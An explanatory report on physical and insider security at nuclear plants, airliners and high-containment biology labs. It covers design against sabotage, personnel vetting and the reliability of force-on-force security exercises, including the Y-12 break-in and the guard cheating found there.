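The designer could instead give each pump its own supply. To stop the cooling, an attacker would then have to disable either the pump or the supply in both pairs. Guards could prevent this by protecting one pump and its supply. They would still have two items to defend, but attackers who got past them would have to do more damage elsewhere before the cooling stopped. That benefit disappears if both pumps are in the same room, where one bomb could destroy them, although the second pump may still be good protection against wear and tear.

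A safety analyst can reasonably ignore a combination of failures that would happen by chance once in ten million years, but a security analyst has to include it because a saboteur can cause it deliberately in an afternoon. The NRC's proposed search for "achievable target sets" is this kind of security analysis.

This analysis is most useful to designers before construction begins. In the *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) advise companies seeking approval for new reactors on how to arrange buildings on a site, and rooms within them, to make sabotage harder. The manual updates a 1981 guide and draws on more than 30 years of work by Sandia National Laboratories. More recently, Sandia (2022) analysed the protection of a hypothetical small reactor.

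### Airliners built to survive an attack

No response force can reach an airliner in flight, so its designers rely more on limiting the damage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets their requirements in section 25.795 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *Security considerations* (2010), an earlier version of that section, requires the cockpit door and the wall around it to withstand an impact of 300 joules, a steady 250-pound pull on the handle, and small-arms fire.

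Larger aircraft, with more than 60 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 100,000 pounds, must also be designed to limit the effects of a bomb. Designers must separate duplicate systems needed for flight and landing, generally by up to about five feet, so that one blast is less likely to destroy both. Where that is impracticable, they must find other ways to help the systems survive. The cargo hold's fire-suppression system has to keep working after fragments hit it or the structure around it shifts. Designers must also keep smoke out of the cockpit, make the cabin easy to search, and provide a "least risk bomb location", where the crew can put a device they find to minimize damage to the structure and controls if it explodes.

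Most of these requirements took decades to become law. In the Federal Register (2008), the FAA traced them to proposals that an international federation of pilots' associations made after bombings and hijackings between the 1960s and early 1980s. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted design standards in 1997, and the FAA put most of them into US law in 2008. The FAA moved much faster on cockpit doors, requiring stronger ones four months after the attacks of September 11. For aircraft already in service, the 2008 rule only required operators of those with more than 60 passenger seats to designate a least-risk location, because moving the wiring and hydraulics would have been expensive.

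A strong door protects the pilots only while it is shut, and they open it for meals and to use the lavatory. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) therefore requires a second barrier on newly built passenger airliners, which the crew must close before they open the door in flight. It must hold an intruder back long enough for a crew member to open and reclose the door, and for at least five seconds. The crew must be able to see through it, but nobody should be able to reach through and touch the door. A crew member detects the attack by seeing someone rush forward, the barrier delays the attacker, and the crew responds by shutting the door, all within a few feet.

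### Aircraft striking reactors

Since 2009, 10 CFR 50.150 has required designers of new US nuclear reactors to show that if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant, the reactor core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, as *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (Nuclear News, 2025) summarises it. The aim is for the design itself to withstand the impact, with less need for operators to act. Plants do not have to stop a hijacked airliner.

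This rule may soon expire. In April 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on many of their regulations. The NRC proposed one for 10 CFR 50.150 that December and withdrew it in January 2026 after six critical submissions, but adopted it in April. According to the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the requirement lapses on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it, which it can do for up to five years at a time. The NRC promised to publish a full cost-benefit analysis and invite comments on it before deciding whether to extend the rule.

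The NRC argued that the requirement had always gone beyond what the law demands for adequate protection. It also said that stronger cockpits and better airport security had made such an attack much less likely, and that another rule already requires plants to plan for large fires and explosions. Critics replied that this other rule deals with coping after an impact and does not affect how designers lay out a reactor. The NRC agreed that the two rules have "slightly different objectives" but maintained that only the one about coping is necessary for adequate protection.

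Its argument about cost concerns newer, smaller reactors. When the NRC adopted the rule in 2009, it had in mind large reactors whose thick containment buildings already protect well against an aircraft. Most of the expected cost was for analysis. Many companies now want to build smaller reactors, some without that kind of containment, and the NRC expects that protecting them would cost substantially more. It believes their smaller size and built-in safety features at least partly make up for the missing containment.

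This may well be true of some designs, but that is a reason to assess them. If an impact could not cause a serious release from a small reactor, the assessment should show this without requiring expensive new walls. If the design does need thick walls to pass, they provide protection that the reactor would otherwise lack. The NRC also noted that it had received more applications for new reactors than it expected in 2009. But more reactors increase the benefits of the rule as well as its costs, and the April rule contains no new estimate of either.

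Another weakness in the argument about cockpits is that the NRC is treating measures that keep hijackers away from the cockpit controls as a reason to drop a measure that would limit the harm if they got there. Defence in depth calls for both, unless the second costs more than it is worth. The NRC has already left the requirement out of Part 53, its new licensing framework. If 10 CFR 50.150 lapses, companies with reactors designed under it could also use the general procedure for plant changes to alter the protective features, though they would still have to evaluate the effect on safety.

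### Building protection in or adding it later

An example from Matter and colleagues can be used to compare stronger equipment with faster guards. A saboteur must get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door to reach a pump, then needs 20 seconds to destroy it. The guards take 120 seconds to respond. Only the alarms at the fence and outer door come early enough, and the probability that the guards interrupt the attack is 0.64. The alarm at the wall comes 104 seconds before the pump would be destroyed, which is 16 seconds too late.

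| Change | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Pump takes 50 seconds to destroy instead of 20 | 0.89 |
| Guards arrive in 100 seconds | 0.89 |
| Guards arrive in 40 seconds | 0.89 |
| Outer door sensor improves from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Tougher pump, 40-second guards and better sensor together | 0.997 |

A casing that added 30 seconds to the time needed to destroy the pump would help as much as guards who arrived 80 seconds sooner. Apart from maintenance, the casing would be a one-time expense. Faster guards would probably need a post nearer the pump, staffed day and night. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes more than four full-time guards on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and training. Over 40 years, that is nearly 170 years of wages. The example is invented, and the guards may already be there for other reasons, but it shows why designers look for inexpensive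 ways to delay attackers close to the target, where the delay gives guards enough time to respond to more of the alarms.

Adding equipment to a finished design can be difficult even when the equipment is simple. The FAA estimated that a secondary cockpit barrier would cost $35,000 per aircraft. It gave the industry two years to prepare, then another year because manufacturers were still getting the barriers certified, FlightGlobal reported. Horizon Air still asked for 12 more months because Embraer had told the airline that the certified barrier for its model of jet could not be installed on Horizon's aircraft, according to Air Data News' *Horizon Air seeks deadline extension for cockpit barrier rule*. JetBlue also asked for a year because Airbus would not have a certified barrier for the A220 in time, according to AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*.

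These were new aircraft, and thousands of older ones have no such barrier. In 2023 the FAA declined to require airlines to fit one to older aircraft, because Congress had asked only for barriers on new aircraft and a broader rule would need a separate process. Pilots' unions called this a known vulnerability, while an airline trade group replied that existing procedures worked. Kirby (2026), in *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*, reported that the largest pilots' union was still pressing for retrofits in August 2026. An airliner can fly for 25 years or more, so a rule that covers only new aircraft leaves older ones without a barrier for many years.

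Built-in protection is more reliable in some ways. A thick wall works at all hours and does not depend on a guard who could be bribed. Equipment that people have to operate or maintain is less dependable. The FAA allows an airline to seek permission to fly with a broken secondary barrier because it does not consider the barrier essential to safe operation. Airlines had earlier voluntarily fitted similar barriers to more than a hundred aircraft, then removed most of them for reasons the FAA does not know.

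Guards, however, unlike walls, can respond to an attack that the site's designer did not foresee. An operator can also retrain and re-equip guards within months when the threat changes, as US plants did after September 11, while a reactor's layout has to last for decades. Some assets have little choice but to rely on guards. A truck carrying nuclear material must be fairly small and light, so it cannot have the walls of a vault, and much of its protection comes from the escorts who travel with it.

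## How are trusted staff kept from stealing or sabotaging?

Fences, alarms and guards keep out people who aren't allowed inside, but an insider already has a badge and may be one of the guards. Known attacks by insiders are rare, so employers have had to learn from a handful of cases, and investigators left important questions unanswered in most of them.

### What investigators found

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 of an apparently deliberate overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no court tried the case. A scientific review found that the spores in the letters were consistent with those in a flask Ivins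 kept, but the link was not "definitive", according to CBS News' *Panel*.

A second panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, studied Ivins's sealed medical records with a judge's permission and reported in 2011. About a year before the Army hired him in 1980, Ivins had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. He left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but named her on his disclosure forms, and the background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax. It said the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", as quoted in KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011).

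That conclusion assumes that Ivins was guilty. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that some of his colleagues continued to defend his innocence, and that the panel's chairman, a longtime FBI consultant, had proposed the panel himself. A commentary in The Hospitalist warned that psychiatrists who advise the police risk bias, and that Ivins's distasteful traits might persuade some readers of his guilt. The investigators who did the background check had the psychiatrist's name and did not contact her. That finding is more secure, because it doesn't depend on who mailed the letters.

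Investigators in Belgium established how an insider sabotaged a nuclear plant but not who did it. On August 5, 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor opened a valve meant for use in a fire, which drained 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the Belgian regulator said neither workers nor the public had been in danger, according to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*. But the reactor did not restart until December 19, as the operator, Electrabel, recounts in *Doel 4*. Repairs cost more than €100 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*.

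Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve. No camera covered the valve, and the badge system was poor. They also found locks filled with glue and evidence that someone had shut down pumps. After seven years, the magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone and left prosecutors to decide whether the suspicions against certain people justified a trial, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*.

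The public knows much less about a 2025 case at another Fort Detrick laboratory, the Integrated Research Facility, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) facility that studies viruses such as Ebola at the highest level of containment. On April 29, the government suspended all experiments there. The NIH's director said that a contractor had risked an outbreak over a "personal dispute". A health department official said the contractor had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel, according to Blaze Media's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. The tampering may not have been the only reason for the suspension, since a source told Fox News of repeated safety incidents going back to the previous administration. In a letter published by Senator Chris Van Hollen's office in early 2026, Maryland lawmakers were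 still asking what the FBI had found and when the suspension had ended.

Courts have established the facts in some older cases. *Evolution of Biosecurity* (Gaudioso and Salerno, 2009) describes a laboratory technician in Dallas who infected 12 co-workers with contaminated pastries in 1996 and received a 20-year sentence, and a Japanese physician who stole bacteria from a national laboratory and put them in food between 1964 and 1966. Investigators later linked the physician to 200 to 400 illnesses and four deaths, though prosecutors charged him only with infecting people. The physician resented Japan's seniority system, and the technician may have wanted revenge on a former boyfriend. Neither had any reported connection to terrorism, so a check against a list of terrorists would probably have cleared both.

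### What each measure can catch

The US Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, written for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, describes three ways an insider can become a threat. A malicious person may get a job by posing as a genuine researcher, an outsider may coerce or manipulate an honest employee, or an employee may start to misuse their access after a major change in their life. A background check before hiring may expose an impostor, but it cannot predict blackmail or a divorce that happens years later.

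Background checks also miss much of an applicant's past. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014) reports on a meeting of universities and the FBI. Participants said that former employers often reveal little, especially about applicants from abroad, because they fear being sued. Criminal records identify only some of the people who might do harm. Participants found they could learn a lot by asking applicants about gaps in their work history and listening to the questions they asked in return.

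Personnel reliability programmes keep checking staff after they are hired. Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes developed them, and they may include medical and psychological examinations, drug tests, credit checks, lie-detector tests and continuing supervision. Much of the information has to come from employees, so the programmes depend on their willingness to disclose it. Someone who expects to lose their job for admitting to depression has a strong reason to hide it, and may also avoid seeing a doctor.

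Under the two-person rule, nobody may enter a sensitive area or do a sensitive task alone. Doel introduced such a rule, which it called "four eyes", only after the sabotage. If the rule had been in place earlier, a lone saboteur would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive companion, and investigators would have had a witness. But the companion has to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong action, such as opening a valve without orders. People who have worked together for years may also stop watching each other. The rule is expensive too, because it can double the staff needed for a task.

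Separation of duties divides a job so that no one can both do something wrong and hide it. For instance, one employee might approve the transfer of a pathogen, another carry it out and a third keep the inventory, so that a thief could not also falsify the records. This is hard to maintain in a laboratory of four people who cover for one another during holidays. Like the two-person rule, it fails if the employees conspire.

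Limiting access to people who need it leaves fewer employees to vet and watch, but those who keep access are often the most capable of doing harm. Ivins had access to anthrax because his job required it. Employees also tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs, so the Federal Select Agent Program suggests periodically reviewing whether each person's duties still require access.

Stock accounting compares what a site should have with what it has. For nuclear material, measurement error limits what this can detect. If a plant processes 1,000 kg of material a year and its measurements are accurate to 0.1%, an employee could remove up to a kilogram, a little at a time, without leaving a discrepancy that clearly pointed to theft. Accounting is even weaker for pathogens, because they multiply, and it doesn't help against sabotage that removes nothing, as at Doel.

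Colleagues can notice changes that an annual check would miss. In the Japanese case, the official investigation began with an anonymous tip to the health ministry. But colleagues may stay silent out of loyalty or fear of retaliation, or they may be deceived. The chairman of the panel on Ivins said people very close to Ivins believed he was innocent because he had hidden his obsessions from them. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so an employer needs a fair way to check them.

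### The rules for Tier 1 agents

US law restricts certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Tier 1 agents, which include the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Since 2012, federal regulations have required laboratories to assess the people who work with Tier 1 agents, before they get access and for as long as they keep it.

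Everyone who wants access to any select agent, Tier 1 or not, must first pass a federal security risk assessment. The FBI checks whether the person falls into a category that the law excludes. The categories include:

- people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives, and unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people in the country illegally
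- people whom an authority has committed to a mental institution or formally found to be dangerous or incompetent because of their mental condition
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- members and agents of terrorist organisations
- citizens of countries that the US government lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents

If a laboratory later discovers that an employee belongs to one of these categories, it must remove the employee's access immediately and notify the government.

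Seeing a psychiatrist, as Ivins did before the Army hired him, would not put anyone on this list. In its *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010), the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, a group of officials from 15 government bodies, also noted that the FBI unit running the assessments lacked legal authority to search mental health records in the database used for checks on gun buyers. The unit therefore could not reliably tell who had been committed to a psychiatric institution.

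For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also assess applicants' suitability itself. The Federal Select Agent Program recommends judging the "whole person", including favourable information and mitigating circumstances. A laboratory might check where applicants have lived, studied and worked, verify their degrees and licences, and ask referees about their honesty, judgment and emotional stability. For supervisors, it might also look at complaints and at how many of their staff have left. An old arrest need not disqualify an applicant, but trying to conceal it counts against them.

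The regulations require a procedure for this assessment but leave most of the details to each laboratory. Interviews, credit checks and drug tests are optional. This lets a small university adapt the process to its staff and to state employment law, but one laboratory could reject a person whom another would accept.

Once employees have access, the laboratory must monitor them and give them a way to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues. Monitoring can include annual performance reviews, health evaluations and repeated checks of criminal records. The guidance recommends letting people opt out of Tier 1 work, so that someone in a crisis can step back before it becomes a security problem. It also recommends an appeals process, protection for people who make reports, and a plan for handling false reports. The laboratory must brief its staff every year on how to recognise and report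 suspicious behaviour.

### Why most people flagged are innocent

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when very few people are dangerous. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. Its screen catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. These rates are invented, and are probably generous to any real test of intentions. On average, the results would be:

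| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Innocent | 500 | 9,498 | 9,998 |

The screen would flag about 500 innocent people to find roughly two guilty ones, and a flagged employee would have only about a 1 in 280 chance of being malicious. The screen would still have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two. To flag only one innocent person for each guilty one, it could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 5,500 innocent people.

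The organisation could give everyone it flagged a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 500 to 25. The chance of missing at least one malicious employee would rise from 19% to 34%, because each would have two chances to pass. In practice the second test would probably help less, since an unusual personality that misled one psychologist might well mislead another.

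Repeating the screen every year would wrongly flag about 40% of innocent employees at least once in ten years, if its errors were independent from year to year.

Screening is still useful, since a cleared employee in this example is about ten times less likely to be malicious than an average one. How the employer treats the people it flags matters most. Talking privately with each of the 500 might take a few weeks of staff time, while dismissing them would remove 5% of the workforce, nearly all of them innocent. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for asking questions but a poor basis for removing someone permanently. Suspicion can do harm even when it leads to no charge. In the anthrax case, investigators suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before they turned to Ivins, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records how they ruled him out.

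The same arithmetic helps to explain two findings about Ivins that seem to conflict. The panel of psychiatrists thought his records should have kept him away from anthrax, yet none of its members believed that a profile of a bioterrorist exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). An employer can reasonably refuse access to someone with a documented history of dangerous behaviour, but it cannot use general traits to pick out the next attacker, because too many harmless people share them.

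### Evidence and objections

Nobody has good figures on how many attacks these measures prevent. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, found very little evidence that the additional tests used in formal reliability programmes could identify dangerous insiders. It recommended against a mandatory national programme for laboratories. Many of the people it consulted thought that attentive leadership and a culture of responsibility were the best defence, but this was professional opinion rather than a measured result.

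The NSABB also argued that institutions already screened their staff extremely well, because very few of the people they put forward failed the federal assessment. This is weak evidence, because the failure rate would also be low if the assessment missed most of the dangerous people.

The evidence has not improved much since then. Participants at the 2013 meeting that Berger and colleagues described found effectiveness extremely hard to measure, and suggested counting, for example, reports of problems. But an increase in reports could mean that staff had become more alert, that more was going wrong, or that colleagues were reporting each other over personal grudges.

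Many scientists object to the intrusion into their private lives. Berger and colleagues warned that qualified, trustworthy people may avoid a job if they have to share their medical history with an employer. Only certain personality disorders have a firmly established link to a particular kind of threat, so employers may collect sensitive information that they cannot interpret. Supporters reply that assessments can give employees a chance to discuss problems without punishment. The Federal Select Agent Program also says that the suitability rules do not override privacy and employment laws. These safeguards help only if staff believe they can answer honestly without ending their careers.

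Discrimination is a particular concern for foreign scientists. The law excludes some people because of their citizenship, whatever they have done. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel also wanted to review foreign nationals more often than every five years and to look for ways to get criminal records from their home countries. Missing records justify asking for more documents, but they do not show that foreign scientists are more dangerous. A laboratory that concentrates on nationality may also give too little attention to a grievance between colleagues.

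The NSABB's broadest objection was that heavy vetting could make laboratories less safe. The most talented young researchers can choose other fields, and those who stay could become isolated from other scientists, which might make an insider attack more likely. Judging by history, the board thought the risk of an insider attack was probably quite small, and that a national programme might do more harm than the insiders it was meant to stop. In 2008, by contrast, a federal commission had argued that the United States should worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists learning biology. The small number of past attacks offers limited reassurance, because even a rare attack could be catastrophic. The 2012 rules were a compromise that required stricter vetting only for Tier 1 agents and left most decisions to each laboratory.

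Recent prosecutions have put further strain on trust. In June 2026, authorities arrested two scientists from the NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, one Dutch and one from Cameroon, and accused them of conspiring to smuggle mpox samples into the country and lying to border agents. FBI tests had confirmed that the virus was inactivated. *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, from KFF Health News, reports that colleagues said any offence seemed to be about paperwork, and that some felt the government was targeting scientists. The laboratory's associate director said the accusations were "not trivial".

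Before the arrests, Senator Tim Sheehy had called for thorough vetting of scientists, "especially those with foreign connections" (Mountain Journal, *RML researchers arrested for smuggling monkeypox virus as lab critics campaign against animal testing*). On October 15, the health department's inspector general announced a review of how the laboratory vets its employees (HHS OIG, *Recent Activity*, 2026).

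## How does anyone know whether the security works?

A regulator judging a site's security has to assess both whether it would stop an attack and whether the operator follows the rules. A nuclear plant may keep every log and training record in order and still lose to a well-planned assault, and a lapse such as a guard's expired certificate doesn't mean the defense would fail. Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to show which plants would withstand one, so regulators stage mock attacks.

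### How a mock attack works

Since 2005, US law has required the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must imitate the design basis threat as closely as practical, and the NRC must limit any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

Under the process the NRC followed through 2025, inspectors first spent a week at the plant, studying its defences and playing out attacks on a model of the site. With advice from US special forces, they chose targets and wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weaknesses. Over the next two weeks the mock attackers rehearsed, and the plant's operator could object to anything it considered unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The mock attack took place the following week. Both sides fired lasers, and sensors registered the hits, while a separate shift of guards kept protecting the plant.

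In an exercise at a reactor, the attackers win if they reach and "destroy" a complete target set, meaning enough equipment that its loss would damage the fuel. The NRC calls that result ineffective. The result is marginal if the attackers destroy only part of the set, and effective if the guards protect it. It is indeterminate if a problem such as a refereeing failure makes the outcome impossible to judge.

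Exercises can reveal weaknesses that a written plan doesn't show. In 2006, GAO described a plant whose security looked impressive, but mock attackers entered its protected area in all three exercises. They reached their targets in two, though problems with the lasers and referees left it unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. Some guards had left their posts after counting as many attackers as the design basis threat includes, which left a hole in the fence unguarded. The company spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and then passed a second test.

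### Results since the 1990s

The NRC ran an earlier version of the programme from 1991 to 2001. By 1998 it had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them the attackers did enough simulated damage to cause a meltdown (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Under pressure from the industry, the NRC ended the programme in the summer of 1998, but restored it after dissenting staff went to the press.

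GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) covers all 80 evaluations held before September 11. Each consisted of several exercises, and the guards lost at least one exercise in 29 of the 80.

| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | At least one defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the occasion | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Recorded as matching the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Plants had up to 12 months' notice, which they could use to hire guards, build barriers and train. Afterwards they could return to their usual defences, because the NRC could only hold them to their written plans. Better-run plants may have prepared more thoroughly, which could explain some of the difference in the table. But the records also missed some of the preparation. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plan required, by an average of 80%. If so, at most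 28 of the 80 plants defended themselves as planned, and at least seven of the 35 in the second row had extra guards. The failure rate for ordinary defences may have been even higher than 54%.

The tests were also easy in other ways. The attackers were off-duty guards and plant managers who had no training in terrorist tactics, and most carried rubber guns, so referees had to guess who had been hit. The NRC never gave the attackers all the capabilities in the design basis threat because, the official in charge said, too many plants would have lost and the programme might have been abolished. The NRC replied that GAO had misrepresented the high level of security at plants in 2003 and overlooked improvements since September 11, but that does not answer the criticism of its tests in the 1990s.

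The NRC relaunched the programme in November 2004 with laser equipment, better-trained attackers and a visit to each plant every three years, and the results have been much better since. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with never more than two in a year. Lyman, a longtime critic, agrees plants have improved significantly, but estimates that 5 to 10% of those tested still fail each year.

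The NRC rated all eight defeats as findings of "very low" security significance, which is surprising because the attackers destroyed everything they needed to. When its inspectors find a serious weakness, they stay at the plant until the operator has fixed it or put a temporary measure in place. This limits how long the weakness lasts after the test, but it may have existed for years before.

### What a small sample proves

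Suppose a regulator holds 20 exercises and the guards win them all. If the true chance of defeat were 14%, the chance of 20 wins in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. The regulator can rule out a chance of defeat above about 14% with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out 10%. In general, the highest chance of defeat compatible with *n* exercises and no defeats at this confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

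| Exercises without a defeat | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A plant that holds one NRC-run exercise every three years would need 60 years to complete 20, and by then its guards, managers and probably its reactor would have changed. Regulators therefore have to average results across many plants, which may hide a few weak sites. The combined defeat rate in 2025 was 6%, or two defeats in 33 exercises, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

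More exercises would narrow that range, but they would not correct for a test that was too easy. If plants had months of warning before each exercise, a thousand exercises would give a very precise estimate only of how well plants do with that much warning.

### Objections to the exercises

Some warning is hard to avoid, since a plant has to bring in a second shift of guards and make sure nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack. By 2005 the NRC had cut the notice to between 8 and 12 weeks. GAO still found that the attacks usually began soon after the agreed period started. It also saw an employee on a safety inspection make gestures that might have revealed that night's targets to the guards. Exercises also stopped as soon as the guards had won, so a win at the fence left the defences inside the building untested.

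Artificial rules can also make guards lose an exercise. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argued that time-outs and simulated actions can distort performance, and that labelling results effective or ineffective had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. It proposed dropping the labels and no longer treating a defeat as a violation in itself, though plants would still have to correct the weaknesses they found. The industry agreed that the changes would put more emphasis on improvement.

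Conflicts of interest are harder to defend. The nuclear industry's trade association manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and two power companies manage the other. The NRC has answered that its inspectors and military advisers supervise the teams, and that it writes the scenarios and supplies the lasers.

The NRC is now giving up much of that control. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April, the commissioners approved the new way of describing results and let plants take a larger part in writing scenarios. When the current round of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and will instead observe one that each plant runs. The industry is also developing a scoring system to limit how many of the attackers' capabilities a scenario can combine. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants, already uses a similar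 system.

Lyman called the planned exercises "akin to a professional wrestling match" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*. He also doubts that the change is legal and points out that the NRC's staff had not offered it to the commissioners as an option. The NRC said the changes reflected the strong security already in place, Bangor Daily News (2026) reported. The agency expects to spend about half as much on security inspections as before, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

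Plants have earned some trust since 2004, but most of the evidence for their good record comes from NRC-run exercises. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declined significantly, but with so few exercises, a decline would be hard to notice. If 18 plants a year each held one exercise and the chance of defeat doubled from 6% to 12%, there would still be no more than two defeats in almost two years out of three, as in every year since 2018. The staff also expected to stop making formal decisions about outcomes, so the annual count of defeats may disappear. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would reduce plants' own drills as well.

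### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 is a DOE plant in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. In June 2003, long before the plant had a real intrusion, its guards won all four parts of a mock-attack exercise, although a computer simulation had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site's manager became suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before, which made the results unreliable. The company that employed the guards had also helped to plan the exercise.

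Current and former guards told the inspectors that cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and that guards had removed the batteries from their laser gear or covered its sensors with tape or mud. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees whom the guards accused denied leaking information.

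By 2012, Y-12 was planning to spend about $150 million a year on security and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on July 28, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside wall and beat on it with a hammer.

The alarms worked, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) traces the failure mainly to how the guards responded. One guard pointed a movable camera at the area but did not notice the intruders on the screen. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The first officer to arrive did not notice the activists until they walked up to the patrol vehicle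 to surrender.

If guards recognise only one real alarm in ten, even a site with perfect sensors will detect only about 10% of intruders. Two months before the break-in at Y-12, a DOE assessment found a high probability of detection there, but it had examined only the alarm system. A senior security official thought that false alarms, and the habit of sending guards to make up for broken equipment, may have made the guards complacent.

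Official reports had rated the site highly since at least 2010. Federal managers based these reports on the contractors' assessments of their own work. Managers also received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody analysed whether the faults together left part of the site exposed. Some federal officials believed they could not order repairs while the contractor had a temporary substitute in place. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that, a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a written test in a patrol vehicle the night before guards were due to take it.

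The break-in is strong evidence against the site's high ratings, because three amateur activists with no inside help got past outer defences meant to stop trained terrorists. It does not prove that a thief could have stolen uranium, since the activists never entered the building.

### Checking that operators follow the rules

Most inspections check compliance, and their results are easy to misread. The NRC made 64 findings in its 2025 security inspections, 48% fewer than the year before. Plants may have improved, but inspectors also checked less, which usually leads to fewer findings. A government shutdown paused inspections for six weeks, and starting in June the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly.

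Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026) found the inspections "fundamentally robust" but inefficient. The NRC is switching from inspections every two years to every three because it believes plants have become more compliant. Its staff acknowledged that problems could take longer to discover if the plants did not find them first.

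Plants have not always been good at that. GAO found that none of the country's 104 reactors reported a security problem serious enough to require a follow-up inspection in 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003. At one plant, guards let several people in without searching them after detectors had found metal in their clothing. NRC inspectors classed this as a type of violation that required neither a written reply nor a check that the plant had corrected it, and the plant kept its rating of "meeting security objectives".

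### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Other industries also rely mainly on compliance checks. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and business. They concluded that four elements matter most:

- leadership, meaning a body with enough authority, money and expertise to run the system
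- requirements that tell companies what they must protect and how well
- verification, through audits, inspections and reports
- enforcement, through penalties or the loss of a benefit such as a government contract

Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the companies, so that they are more likely to accept the rules.

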